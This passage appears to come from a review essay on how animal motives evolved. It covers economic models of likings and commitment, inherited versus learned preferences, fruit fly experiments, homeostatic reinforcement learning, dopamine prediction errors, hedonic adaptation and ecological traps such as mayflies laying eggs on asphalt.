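If the problem is that animals make mistakes, selection might have corrected the mistakes. Samuelson and Swinkels answer with an example in which an animal chooses whether to accept or reject an option. Its chance of success if it accepts is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the animal can see this chance exactly. Its chance if it rejects is always 1/3, but the animal doesn't know this and relies on a signal that is just a random number between 0 and 1.

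Without a liking, the animal accepts whenever the sign for accepting is higher than the sign for rejecting. It succeeds half the time, no better than if it always accepted. A liking of 1/3 raises its success rate to about 52.5 per cent. If it knew that rejecting always gave a 1/3 chance of success, it would succeed 55.6 per cent of the time.

In the model, the animal uses one rule to turn every sign into a probability. Changing that rule does not help, because any rule that gives higher estimates for higher signs will still favour the higher sign. To do better without a liking, the animal would have to treat the two signs differently, because one is accurate and the other is worthless.

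Samuelson and Swinkels accept that no real animal uses a single rule for everything. They rely on the weaker claim that an animal cannot have an accurate rule for every situation it meets. They also argue that selection can adjust tastes more easily than knowledge. If people differ slightly in how much they like carrots, selection can favour those whose taste serves them best, however complicated the link between carrots and healthy children. Building an understanding of vitamin A into the brain from birth would take many more changes. They point out that a basic grammar fits into a couple of dozen pages, while even today's rudimentary knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands.

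This is plausible, though they do not measure how hard either change would be. A taste and a belief are also less different than they look, because an unshakeable belief that eating is always 0.1 better than it seems would lead to exactly the same choices as a liking worth 0.1. The model shows that something has to make up that 0.1, and a fixed taste is one way to do it.

Selection favours an added motive less strongly where individuals can safely correct their own errors. Suppose a swamp with poisonous snakes kills one visitor in 1,000 and gives the rest no warning, while a poisonous mushroom kills two eaters in 1,000 and makes the others ill. Eating the mushroom once is more dangerous than visiting the swamp once. But someone who wrongly thinks the swamp is safe will keep going back, and has a 63 per cent chance of dying within 1,000 visits. Someone who makes the same mistake about the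 mushroom will almost always survive and learn from the illness. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why many people fear even snakes they know to be harmless, while few fear mushrooms.

In *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, Korb and Brumley (2015) accept that likings compensate for errors in an animal's estimates, but they argue that animals also tend to like actions that contribute to fitness. Likings probably evolved before the ability to predict, they argue, and at that stage animals that did not like what was good for them would have died out. They object to the view, which they attribute to Samuelson and Swinkels, that how much an animal likes an action is unrelated to how much the action contributes to fitness. This attribution is doubtful, because Samuelson and Swinkels expect actions with large benefits to attract strong likings, other things being equal.

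They tested this with simulated agents that chose between two actions and passed on their likings and estimates with small mutations. In runs where the agents at first underrated one action, the average liking for it reached 0.84 when likings evolved from the start and estimates began to evolve later. When estimates evolved first, it reached only 0.40. However, each action's chance of success stayed fixed throughout a run, apart from the effects of crowding, so any liking strong enough to make an agent choose the better action worked as well as any other. Samuelson and Swinkels had set this case aside as trivial. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about how strong likings should be when the value of an action varies.

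A desire for descendants could still be useful. In both economic models, the best utility function includes fitness or success as well as the likings. Rayo and Robson note that one can rewrite their function using only actions and circumstances, since these together determine fitness, so an animal could have suitable desires without any idea of offspring. The models do not explain why most animals seem to have only the likings, but part of the reason is probably that births are too rare to learn from easily.

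### Options in view

Samuelson and Swinkels use the same model to explain temptation. A person may be happy with a salad until somebody grills a steak nearby. In standard economic theory, the steak should not affect how much she enjoys the salad if she still chooses the salad. When it does, economists call her preferences choice-set dependent.

The explanation starts with the decisions whether to hunt for meat and whether to eat meat already on hand. In one example, accepting succeeds about 56 per cent of the time in both situations, and rejecting succeeds 50 per cent of the time. But a hunt's chance of success varies from 1/8 to 1, and the hunter can tell what it is. With meat on hand, the chance varies only from 3/8 to 3/4. His judgement is therefore more useful before a hunt, and selection should leave him freer to follow it. The best push towards accepting is 1/8 for the hunt and 3/8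 for the meat on hand.

A single fixed liking for meat cannot be the right strength both for a man deciding whether to leave home for a steak and for the same man with a steak in front of him. A liking of 1/8, combined with a penalty of 1/4 for leaving meat uneaten when it is in view, gives the right push in each situation. If he stays at home, he sees no steak and incurs no penalty. If he turns down a steak on the table, he feels worse than if he had never seen it.

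This would explain why people put the cashews away before dinner, and why someone who is certain to keep to her diet might still avoid a steakhouse, since resisting is unpleasant. Impatience alone does not account for this, because people could reach cashews in the cupboard almost as quickly as those on the table, but only the ones on the table bother them.

Samuelson and Swinkels support this account with everyday experience and some psychological studies of visible temptations. This evidence shows that such preferences exist, but not that they evolved for this reason. The predictions also depend on fine details: in another of their examples, the best utility function gives the animal a stronger incentive in the situation where its information is better. A real test would need an independent measure of how reliable people's information about hunting and eating used to be.

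If the account is right, a strong urge is evidence, and someone who wanted to reason well would consider it. Samuelson and Swinkels mention pregnant women's distaste for certain foods, which turned out to contain toxins that can reach the fetus. A woman would have been wise to trust the distaste long before anyone knew this. Samuelson and Swinkels would not trust an urge to gain 20 pounds before winter as much, because famine is now less likely.

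### Vromen's criticism

Vromen questions whether the creatures in such models ever existed. In Robson's earlier papers, which Vromen criticises, animals that act on inherited utilities compete with automata whose genes dictate every choice. Vromen finds no evidence that human ancestors ever competed with anything so simple, and points out that genes influence behaviour only indirectly, by guiding how an animal develops. The same objection applies to Rayo and Robson's creature, which has a reward for every situation. Rayo and Robson partly concede this by saying that people may have ended up with fixed desires and reasoning through harmless historical accident.

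Robson had also argued that a brain needs fewer resources to store utilities than to store a separate instruction for each choice. With 100 foods, it would need 100 utilities but 4,950 instructions, one for each pair. Vromen replies that an automaton need not store its responses in pairs. The calculation also mixes up the resources needed to evolve a capacity, to grow the brain tissue for it and to use it. Comparing utilities takes effort every time an animal makes a choice, but Robson counts that effort only once.

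Another difficulty is that Robson believes preferences evolved before reasoning, yet the animal in the two-lever problem already needs enough intelligence to keep a running total of its rewards over many trials. An animal that remembered only its last reward might keep switching between the levers forever, even with the right utilities. Vromen concludes that Robson has really explained the advantage of better memory and reasoning.

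Vromen thinks a more likely alternative is a collection of specialised mechanisms for finding food, choosing mates, avoiding predators and so on. Each responds to its own cues, and behaviour stays flexible because different circumstances activate different mechanisms. People make many mistakes with a simple rule of logic but do much better when the task is to catch someone cheating on an agreement. Tooby and Cosmides, whose work Vromen draws on, take this as a sign of a specialised mechanism for detecting cheats.

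One of Rayo and Robson's examples fits this alternative just as well. Monkeys are not born afraid of snakes, but they readily learn to fear them by watching another monkey react with fear. It is much harder to teach them to fear flowers this way. In Rayo and Robson's model, an individual gives more weight to what others do where the ancestral evidence is more precise. A learning mechanism specialised for snakes would produce the same result without weighing evidence.

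This criticism could do the most damage to Samuelson and Swinkels's argument, because specialised mechanisms could interpret signs of food by one rule and signs of danger by another. Animals would then make fewer of the mistakes that preferences are supposed to correct. But a mechanism that makes a monkey afraid of snakes does not make it want descendants, so the case for more immediate motives still holds.

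### Motives that others can see

So far, a fully informed individual has needed only the desire for fitness. That desire is no longer enough when others can see what she wants and respond to it. The standard example is a duopoly, a market with two firms, where profit corresponds to fitness.

The firms produce *q*₁ and *q*₂ units at no cost, and the price is 1 − *q*₁ − *q*₂. A firm that cares only about profit does best to produce (1 − *q*)/2 when its rival produces *q*. If both firms care only about profit, each produces 1/3, the price is 1/3 and each earns 1/9, or about 0.111.

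Now suppose that the first firm also values its own output at 1/4 per unit, perhaps because its owner enjoys running a large business. It maximises

*q*₁(1 − *q*₁ − *q*₂) + *q*₁/4

and so produces (5/4 − *q*₂)/2. The second firm knows this and still wants only profit. The two rules are consistent only if the first firm produces 1/2 and the second 1/4. The price falls to 1/4, and the first firm earns 0.125 in actual profit, without counting its enjoyment. The second earns only 0.0625.

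The first firm earns more money because its owner also cares about size, which commits the firm to producing a lot. With its rival producing 1/4, the firm could earn about 0.141 by cutting its own output to 3/8, but the rival would not have gone down to 1/4 against a firm that would make that cut.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, show that some bias of this kind increases a player's payoff in almost every game where players choose from a continuous range of actions. A bias has a direct effect, because the player no longer makes the most profitable choice, and an indirect effect, because the others adjust. Near the best choice, a small mistake barely reduces the payoff. If the first firm values its output at only 0.01 per unit, the direct effect lowers its profit by about 0.00004, while the cut in its rival's output raises its profit by about 0.0011.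 The theorem does not specify the direction of the bias, since players do better by being slightly generous in some games and slightly spiteful in others.

Thomas Schelling described the value of such commitments in 1960, and the economist Robert Frank later applied the idea to emotions. In Frank's view, as Sterelny summarises it in *From fitness to utility*, moral emotions evolved both to motivate decent behaviour and to advertise it, because people who seem trustworthy attract better partners and the best way to seem good is to be good.

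A visible bias helps the individual that has it but not necessarily the population. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) models a population in which more profitable types become more common, for a family of games very similar to this duopoly. Its formula, applied to the duopoly, gives a population in which every firm values its output at 1/5 per unit. Each firm then produces 0.4 and earns 0.08, less than the 0.111 that pure profit-maximisers would earn among themselves. But a pure profit-maximiser competing against one of these firms would earn even less, about 0.071.

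The argument from commitment is separate from the one about missing information, though both give reasons for having motives other than fitness. A chimpanzee's evident determination to have a fruit may persuade a rival to leave it alone, but it has no effect on the fruit itself. Commitment therefore helps explain generosity and spite more than a taste for sugar.

### Hidden motives

The gain disappears if the rival cannot see the motive, because the rival then does not cut its output to offset the direct loss from the bias. If the second firm takes its competitor for an ordinary profit-maximiser and produces 1/3, the first firm, which still values its output at 1/4 per unit, produces about 0.458. The price drops to about 0.208 and the first firm earns about 0.095, less than the 0.111 it would have earned by caring only about profit.

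The bias would still disappear if the rival learned from experience that firms in this market tend to produce a lot, because the rival could respond only to what is typical. In a market where every firm values its output at 1/5 per unit and produces 0.4, a firm that secretly cared only about profit would produce 0.3 and earn 0.09, while the others earned 0.08. Firms like it would become more common until the bias was gone.

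Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied this question for games in general in 2007. They found that when nobody can observe anyone else's motives, a population can settle only on behaviour that is a Nash equilibrium in fitness, as when all the trees have trunks. Individuals may still have motives other than fitness, but only ones that lead to the same behaviour.

Most real motives are partly visible to others. Heifetz and colleagues studied a version of their game in which each player sees the other's bias with some random error, up to a fixed limit. Biases still survived, because a player with a large enough bias could not pass for one without any. In Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's model, even a small chance of seeing an opponent's motives perfectly could destabilise otherwise stable behaviour. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, found that this depends on how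 much an observer learns. If each observation reveals almost nothing, strict equilibria, in which anyone who changed their behaviour alone would do worse, remain stable however often the observations occur.

According to *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2019), even when motives are hidden, selection favours pure self-interest only if the population is large and well mixed, so that individuals with a rare new motive almost never meet each other. If offspring settle near their parents, individuals with the new motive meet each other more often. Selection then favours individuals who care partly about their own payoff and partly about what would happen if others acted as they do.

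## Fixed responses, drives, learned preferences and plans

In the economists' models, a motive is a number attached to an outcome or an action. In animals, several mechanisms have a similar effect, and selection fixes more of the behaviour in advance in some than in others.

A greylag goose that sees an egg just outside her nest stretches out her neck and rolls it back with the underside of her bill. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen reported in 1938 that if someone took the egg away halfway, the goose often kept drawing her bill towards the nest with nothing under it. She inherits both the cue and the movement. Inheritance specifies less of the response to thirst. Every thirsty animal needs water, but whether it should walk to a river or look for juicy fruit depends on where it lives.

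| | What selection fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed response** | A cue and the action that follows it | Only when the cue turns up |
| **Drive** | A bodily variable and its normal range | Which actions restore it |
| **Learned preference** | The primary rewards and a way of learning | Which other things the animal comes to like |
| **Plan** | How good certain outcomes are, and an ability to predict them | The route to them and the goals along the way |

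Ordinary behaviour combines fixed responses, drives, learned preferences and plans. A thirsty chimpanzee may plan a route to a stream whose sound she has learned to like, and she swallows by reflex when she drinks.

### What to inherit and what to learn

Frankenhuis et al. describe problems of this sort as a division of labour between evolution and development. A simple rule would be that selection can fix responses to conditions that stay constant across generations, while an animal should learn what differs between generations but stays constant within its life, and plan for what changes within its life.

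The part about learning goes back to a 1991 model by David Stephens, who also ran the blue jay experiments. Bergman and Feldman (1994) report in *On the Evolution of Learning* that Stephens concluded learning helps with events that change between generations but are regular within one. Change alone is not enough, because if the best food switched at random every day, yesterday's experience would not help an animal find it.

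*Breaching the Bottleneck* (Arnold, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation that separates all three timescales. An agent has ten steps to reach a target on a plane, and it sees the target's position through a rotated view. The target's direction changes on every trial, the angle of rotation changes only between lives, and the presence of some rotation never changes. A standard reinforcement learner needed more than 3,000 trials to do well. After evolution modified the learning process, agents learned about 300 times faster. They had stopped using the reward and relied on other information, presumably how the target seemed to shift when they moved. Evolution had built in the structure of the problem, so each agent only had to find its own angle.

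However, the agents handled the new target on each trial by looking at it, which hardly counts as planning. An animal needs to plan for a change only if it can neither sense the right option directly nor relearn it in time. The rule also needs correcting to account for thirst. The amount of water in the body changes by the hour, but an inherited drive copes well because a body short of water always needs more. Only the relation between the cue and the right response has to stay constant.

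A little arithmetic makes the choice between inheriting and learning more exact. Suppose that one of two foods is the better one in a fraction *f* of generations, and that early experience points an individual to the better food with probability *r*. An inherited preference for the usual winner is right with probability *f*, and a learner is right with probability *r*. If learning costs nothing, it is right more often when

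*r* > *f*

In *What makes information valuable*, McLinn and Stephens make the same comparison for signals within an animal's lifetime. Their model predicts that an animal will follow a signal when the signal is more reliable than the environment is certain, and will otherwise choose the most common option.

Learners can multiply faster than carriers of an inherited preference even if they are wrong more often. This is because a whole generation shares the mistakes of an inherited preference, while learners can err independently. Suppose the right food leads to 2 offspring and the wrong one to 0.5, and the inherited preference is right in 80 per cent of generations. Its carriers then multiply in the long run by 2^0.8 × 0.5^0.2, or about 1.52, per generation. Learners who are right only 75 per cent of the time, but err independently, multiply by 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 0.5, or about 1.63. If misleading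 seasons made all the learners err together, they would multiply by only about 1.41.

Learning also has opportunity costs, the benefits an animal forgoes while it finds out what to do, as Dunlap and Stephens (2016) point out in *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning*. A learner can start with inherited preferences. For example, a fly might inherit a mild liking for one fruit but avoid it after a bad experience. In *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) object to sorting behaviour into learned and innate, because the two components can affect each other's evolution.

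### Thirty generations of flies

Biologists find these ideas hard to test. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) explain in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* that comparisons between species depend on assumptions about an evolutionary past that is often unknowable. In *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, Dunlap and Stephens (2009) avoided this problem by designing the evolutionary past of their fruit flies.

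In each generation, the flies first encountered two fruit-flavoured foods, one of which contained bitter quinine. They then laid eggs on the same two foods without the quinine, and the researchers reared only the eggs from one of them. The researchers could therefore vary *f* and *r* separately. Rearing eggs from the same fruit in every generation made the best choice fixed, and putting the quinine in the fruit whose eggs would not be reared made experience reliable. Over 30 generations, some patterns of change favoured learning and others selected against it, in line with the comparison between *f* and *r*. Because the environment changed in both cases, the experiment counts against the older, vaguer idea that a changing world favours learning.

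The result of the comparison can also depend on the cue. John Garcia and Robert Koelling showed this in 1966 by giving rats flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a click with each lick. They then made some of the rats ill and gave others electric shocks. Rats that had been ill avoided the flavour but took little notice of the light and click. Shocked rats did the reverse. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of what young animals know before they have much experience, describes both findings as predispositions that ease or hinder particular associations. Psychologists call this prepared learning.

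Rats also link a flavour to illness that starts long after they drink, although in most experiments animals learn only when a reward or punishment follows quickly. A sick rat has done hundreds of things since its last meal, but it behaves as though only something it tasted could have made it ill, which partly solves the credit-assignment problem.

In a later experiment, Dunlap and Stephens produced such a bias. They paired quinine with colours and with odours, made one pairing reliable and the other unreliable, and bred the flies for 40 generations. Dunlap told UMSL (2014), her university's news service, that they had evolved populations that "learned about odor better than color and color better than odor". The result supports the usual explanation of the rats' behaviour, that taste predicted illness among their ancestors and lights did not. The evolved populations were lost when the pandemic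 shut down Dunlap's laboratory, according to the laboratory's page *Experimental evolution of cognition* (Cognition on the Wing).

Prepared learning doesn't require a separate mechanism for each kind of cue, though it looks like evidence for Vromen's specialised mechanisms. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning* treats it as one associative process with different settings for different cues. For example, a rat's estimate of what made it ill might change a lot after a new taste and very little after a new sound.

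### Drives and the set point

The psychologist Clark Hull, whose theory of motivation dominated the field in the 1940s and 1950s, proposed that an event reinforces behaviour by reducing a drive. Water rewards a thirsty rat because it makes the rat less thirsty. A modern version appears in Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. It describes the body's state by a list of variables *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, such as water and glucose, each with an ideal value or set point *h*\*. The drive is the overall distance from the set points:

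*D*(*H*) = (Σ |*h*ᵢ\* − *h*ᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/*m*)

The sum runs over all the variables, and *n* and *m* control how the distance translates into motivation. If an event changes the body's state from *H* to *H* + *K*, its reward is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

*r* = *D*(*H*) − *D*(*H* + *K*)

Taking *n* = 4 and *m* = 2 keeps the arithmetic simple, because the drive for a single variable is then the square of the shortage.

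| State of the animal | Drink | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units short of water | 1 unit | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 units short of water | 2 units | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 unit short of water | 1 unit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Not short of anything | 1 unit | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 short of water, 4 short of food | 1 unit | 18.4 | 16.5 | 1.9 |

Water is more rewarding to a thirstier animal and becomes unpleasant once the animal has had enough. The second drink brings less reward than the first, so an animal 3 units short of water prefers one certain unit (a reward of 5) to an even chance of two units or nothing (an average reward of 4). In the last row, hunger makes water less rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin cite similar effects in real animals, such as hunger suppressing sexual behaviour.

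They also prove that an animal which maximises these rewards keeps its body as close to the set points as it can, provided that it values earlier rewards more than later ones. Without that condition, a detour away from the set point would not change the total reward. An animal 3 units short that goes straight to its set point earns 9. If it first lets the shortage grow to 10 units, it loses 91 and then gains 100, which also totals 9, even though the larger shortage might kill it. But if a reward is worth 10 per cent less one step later, the detour is worth −91 + 90, or −1.

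Hull's theory had trouble explaining why food injected into a vein reduces hunger without acting as a reward. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates the benefit of food or water from its taste and feel in the mouth. They cite an experiment with thirsty birds that had learned to peck a green key for water. The researchers then stopped the green key from giving water and added a yellow one, which put water in the mouths of some birds and sent it by tube to the stomachs of the others. Birds that got water in the mouth soon switched to the yellow key and pecked until they had had enough, but the other birds never adopted it. Yet when birds received water by both routes, the total amount determined when they stopped.

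So the reward comes from sensations in the mouth, while the drive depends on the body's actual state. As with the chimpanzee's sweet tooth, the signal comes before the benefit. The signal can also be wrong. Animals want saccharin even though it has no calories, presumably because its taste leads the brain to overestimate how much it will benefit them.

A drive can operate before a shortage occurs. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals received a distinctive cue before daily injections of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the injections lowered the animals' temperature less and less. On the ninth day, they got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

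### Curiosity without a need

Hull's theory lost credibility mainly because animals remain active even when they have no unmet bodily needs. In 1950 Harry Harlow and colleagues gave rhesus monkeys mechanical puzzles, and the monkeys learned to take them apart without a food reward. Three years later, Robert Butler found that monkeys in a closed box would learn which of two doors to push when the only reward was a look at the room outside. This kind of behavior does not require a large brain. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) mentions bumblebees that roll small balls with no external reward.

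Hull's defenders could reply that monkeys have a drive to manipulate things, a phrase Harlow himself used, but the only evidence for this drive was the behaviour it was supposed to explain, because nobody could identify a bodily shortage that the puzzles relieved. Keramati and Gutkin's equation doesn't solve this problem. It gives an animal with every variable at its set point a drive of zero, so any change to the animal's body can only increase the drive, and no outcome can have a positive reward. The equation avoids other faults of Hull's theory, but curiosity needs a separate reward, such as the novelty bonus that helped Singh and colleagues' agents find worms.

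### How a light comes to be worth something

Hull also struggled to explain why animals work for things that meet no need, such as a light that comes on before food. Theories of reinforcement learning explain this by prediction errors. Let *V* be the reward an animal expects to follow from its present situation, *r* the reward it actually gets next and *V*′ the further reward it expects from the situation after that. The error is

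δ = *r* + γ*V*′ − *V*

where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The animal then moves its estimate part of the way towards what happened, replacing *V* with *V* + αδ.

Suppose a light comes on shortly before a drop of juice worth 1, α is 0.2, and the delay is short enough to ignore γ. At first the light predicts nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1 and the light's value rises to 0.2. The next error is 0.8, which raises the value to 0.36. After ten pairings the light's value is about 0.89, and the juice produces an error of about 0.11. When the light comes on unexpectedly, it now produces an error of about 0.89 itself. Cues that precede the light can then gain value from it, as the steps on the way to food did for the Q-learning agents.

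In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from dopamine-releasing neurons in monkeys' brains and found a pattern much like this one. At first, the neurons fired in a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a monkey had learned that a light predicted the juice, they fired at the light and hardly responded to the juice. When the light came on but no juice followed, firing dropped at about the time the juice was due. In the example, a missing reward would give an error of −0.89.

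Researchers still disagree about what dopamine does with this signal. Robson and Robalino report that Schultz stresses its role in learning, while Kent Berridge thinks it makes an animal want something and points to cases of learning without dopamine. An experiment by Berridge and Mike Robinson in 2013 suggests that an animal's response to a cue does not depend only on a stored value. Rats learned that a lever appeared just before extremely salty water was squirted into their mouths, and they shrank from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats short of sodium, probably for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it before they had tasted the salt again.

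Each rat's brain must have combined what the lever predicted with what its body now lacked, because a single stored negative value for the lever could have changed only through new experience. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* extends Keramati and Gutkin's theory to describe how the brain might adjust learned values in this way. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the reward equation to salt itself. In that model, salt rewards an animal that is short of it and punishes one that has enough.

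### Habits and goals

A rat may press a lever for food because it wants the food, or because it has pressed so often that the sight of the lever is enough to make it press. Its behavior looks the same in both cases until the food loses its value. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then gave the rats pellets in a different setting and made them ill afterwards, until the rats stopped eating the pellets. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it now delivered nothing.

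This last step prevents the rats from learning during the test that the lever leads to something nasty. A rat that presses less must be putting two facts together, that the lever produces pellets and that pellets are no longer good. The rats did press less, so their behaviour was directed at a goal. Adams found a year later that the drop in pressing depended on practice. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the illness, but rats that had earned 500 had formed a habit and pressed about as much as before.

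Habits fit the rule about timescales quite well. An action that has worked 500 times will probably work again, and repeating it takes less effort than working out its consequences. The same test has been harder to apply to people. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that five attempts to turn people's actions into habits through more practice had failed. A few days of pressing buttons may be a poor way to produce habits, so this doesn't show that people lack them.

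Planning requires knowledge of how the world is laid out, and animals collect some of it before they need it. Arnold and colleagues note that rats learn their way around a maze without any reward. In a 1930 experiment, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander through a maze for ten days without food at the end. When they added food on the eleventh day, the rats almost immediately made as few wrong turns as others that had found food there all along.

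The ability to plan does not give an animal new final goals. Tolman's rats used their knowledge of the maze to get food, which they already wanted, and Adams and Dickinson's rats stopped pressing the lever because they had come to dislike the pellets. A planner needs some measure of how good each outcome is, and in these experiments that measure came from the taste of food and the experience of being ill.

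### Why pleasure adapts

A monkey has almost no dopamine response to juice it fully expects. People's satisfaction seems to depend on expectation too, and fades as they get used to good fortune. In 2007 the economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker gave an evolutionary explanation of this, and Robson and Samuelson (2011) extended it in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*. The explanation relies on two limits: pleasure depends on chemical processes in the brain that have a minimum and a maximum strength, and an animal cannot reliably tell two nearly equal pleasures apart.

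Neither limit would matter much alone. Selection could make the differences between pleasures obvious if the range were unlimited, and an animal could tell even tiny differences apart if its precision were perfect. Given both limits, an animal does best when most of the range covers the options it is currently likely to meet.

Robson and Robalino analyse a simple version in which an animal choosing between two rewards can tell only which of several bands each falls into. Suppose rewards are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and nine evenly spaced thresholds divide them into ten bands. The two rewards fall in the same band one time in ten, and the animal then guesses wrong half the time, so it makes the wrong choice 5 per cent of the time. In a lean season, rewards range only from 0 to 0.2. The old thresholds divide that range into two bands, and the error rate rises to 25 per cent.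 If all nine thresholds move into the new range, the error rate returns to 5 per cent.

The animal can make this adjustment without knowing what season it is, if the edges of a band move slightly closer together whenever a reward lands in it. If pleasure depends on how many thresholds a reward exceeds, the same fruit is more enjoyable in the lean season. A fruit worth 0.11 exceeds one threshold in the good season and five in the lean one. When conditions keep improving, the thresholds lag behind and most rewards are better than the thresholds are set for. Robson and Robalino suggest this as a reason why people like their incomes to rise.

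Some evidence from the brain fits this picture. William Stauffer, Armin Lak and Schultz worked out how much two monkeys valued different amounts of juice by finding the guaranteed amount that each monkey considered as good as a gamble. When the monkeys then received unexpected juice, their dopamine response to each amount closely followed the value calculated from their choices. This suggests that utility can be a physical quantity in the brain, subject to the limits and noise of neurons, but it does not show that the quantity is pleasure. Dopamine may have more to do with wanting food, while the enjoyment of eating seems to involve opioid receptors.

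Robson and Samuelson conclude that selection should make people overestimate how happy an improvement in their circumstances will make them. A forager who moved to a valley with twice as much fruit could raise more children there. But her pleasure would adjust after the move, and an ordinary day in the valley would feel about as good as an ordinary day at home does now. If she took this into account, she would have little reason to go. Selection should therefore favor foragers who choose as though their pleasure would not adjust.

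People make a similar mistake about living in California. In a 1998 study by David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman, students in Michigan expected Californians to be happier, but students in the two places reported about equal satisfaction with their lives. Schkade and Kahneman saw this as a sign that people might choose badly. In Robson and Samuelson's model, the overestimate leads to the choice that is best for fitness, though a student thinking of moving to California may care about something else. The survey cannot show whether pleasure adapted as the model describes, because it compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone who moved.

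### One scale or many

Hunger, thirst, fear and curiosity can call for different actions, and an animal has to choose between them. This choice may not require the brain to measure everything on a single scale. In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh and two colleagues argued that maximising a single reward could account for all intelligence. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that animals have several primary objectives, and that reproduction does not itself reinforce behaviour, although selection favours it. Even an animal's response to salt involves separate signals from the tongue, the gut and the blood.

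Keramati and Gutkin's equation combines any number of needs into one drive, and a more urgent need can have a steeper effect on that drive. Vamplew and colleagues argue that no single reward could combine pain with hunger, because pain needs an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours or days, but this difference in urgency doesn't rule out a single reward. Hamidi and Deacon accept that one scale can handle differences in urgency, but argue against a single scale because some needs act as limits. For example, an animal may have to gather as much food as possible without exceeding a certain risk of death.

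Suppose that foraging all day brings in 10 units of food at a 4 per cent risk of death, hiding brings in nothing at no risk, and the animal's risk must not exceed 2 per cent. The best plan is to forage half the time, for 5 units. Now suppose the animal instead maximises a single reward that gives one point per unit of food and subtracts *w* points for each percentage point of risk. Foraging all day scores 10 − 4*w* and hiding scores zero, so the animal should forage all day if *w* is below 2.5 and always hide if it is above 2.5. If *w* is 2.5, every mixture scores zero, so the animal has no reason to prefer foraging half the time.

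The mathematics is correct, but real predators do not impose a hard limit on risk. A 2.1 per cent risk of death reduces an animal's expected number of offspring only slightly more than a 2 per cent risk does. The vole in McNamara and colleagues' model has no risk limit, yet it still divides its time between feeding and hiding, because food is worth less to it once its reserves have recovered. Some bodily variables, such as temperature, do have limits beyond which no animal survives, but a drive that rises steeply near the limit will usually keep an animal away from it.

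A stronger reason for keeping the motives separate is that an animal's needs change. The rats that nibbled the salt lever had remembered that it predicted salt, not only how bad the salt had been. More generally, Vamplew and colleagues argue that a learner which tracks several kinds of reward separately can change its behaviour at once when its priorities change, whereas one that has recorded only the total has to learn again from scratch. But the rat could still compare its options on a common scale when it chooses, by storing its knowledge of salt, food and danger separately and then working out what each is worth in its present state.

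Brain recordings give some support to each side. Robson and Robalino cite research in which pleasures as different as food and music involve similar circuits, which would fit a common currency. Hamidi and Deacon cite recordings in which individual dopamine neurons respond to errors in predicting different features of a reward, rather than all carrying the same signal. In either case, an animal that usually chooses consistently will look as if it has one scale, because we can learn very little from its choices about how its brain compared the options.

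## How motives and fitness separate when the environment changes

An animal's motives evolved under its ancestors' conditions. Suppose that eating *s* units of sugar a day adds 10*s* − *s*² to the animal's fitness. The figures in this example are only illustrative.

| Sugar eaten per day | Benefit |
|---|---|
| 2 | 16 |
| 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 25 |
| 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 |

If the forest never supplies more than 4 units, an animal that always wants more sugar does as well as one that would stop at 5, because neither ever reaches 5. Selection therefore doesn't favour the second animal, and if a mechanism for stopping takes any resources to build, selection favours the first. Suppose the supply then rises to 10 units, while the animals' motives and the effect of sugar on the body stay the same. The animal that always wants more eats all 10 and gets no benefit, while the one that stops at 5 gets a benefit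 of 25.

Here a motive operates beyond the range in which it evolved. A motive can also fail because a cue no longer predicts its old outcome, as when an insect lays its eggs on a road that looks like water. Or another organism may exploit the motive by supplying its trigger without the benefit that used to come with it. These failures need different remedies. An animal that eats too much sugar benefits from eating less, but an insect gains nothing by laying fewer eggs on a road. If an animal evolves resistance to an exploiter, the exploiter can change its methods.

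### Evolutionary traps

In an evolutionary trap, a once reliable cue leads an organism to prefer an option that now lowers its fitness. When the option is a place to live or breed, biologists usually call it an ecological trap. *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps* distinguishes severe traps, which animals prefer to better places, from equal-preference traps, which they choose as readily as better ones.

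To establish that a place is an ecological trap, a researcher has to show that animals choose it when a better one is available, and that they survive or reproduce less well there. The researcher should also have some reason to think that the cue the animals follow used to be reliable. Finding many animals in a bad place is not enough, because stronger rivals may have driven them there.

Mayflies are one of the best-known cases. They spend most of their lives in water as nymphs, then emerge as adults for a very short time to mate and lay eggs. Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, studied six species that emerge from a mountain stream near Budapest. A female normally lays her 6,000 to 9,000 eggs on water, but many females were laying them on a dry road beside the stream, where all the eggs die.

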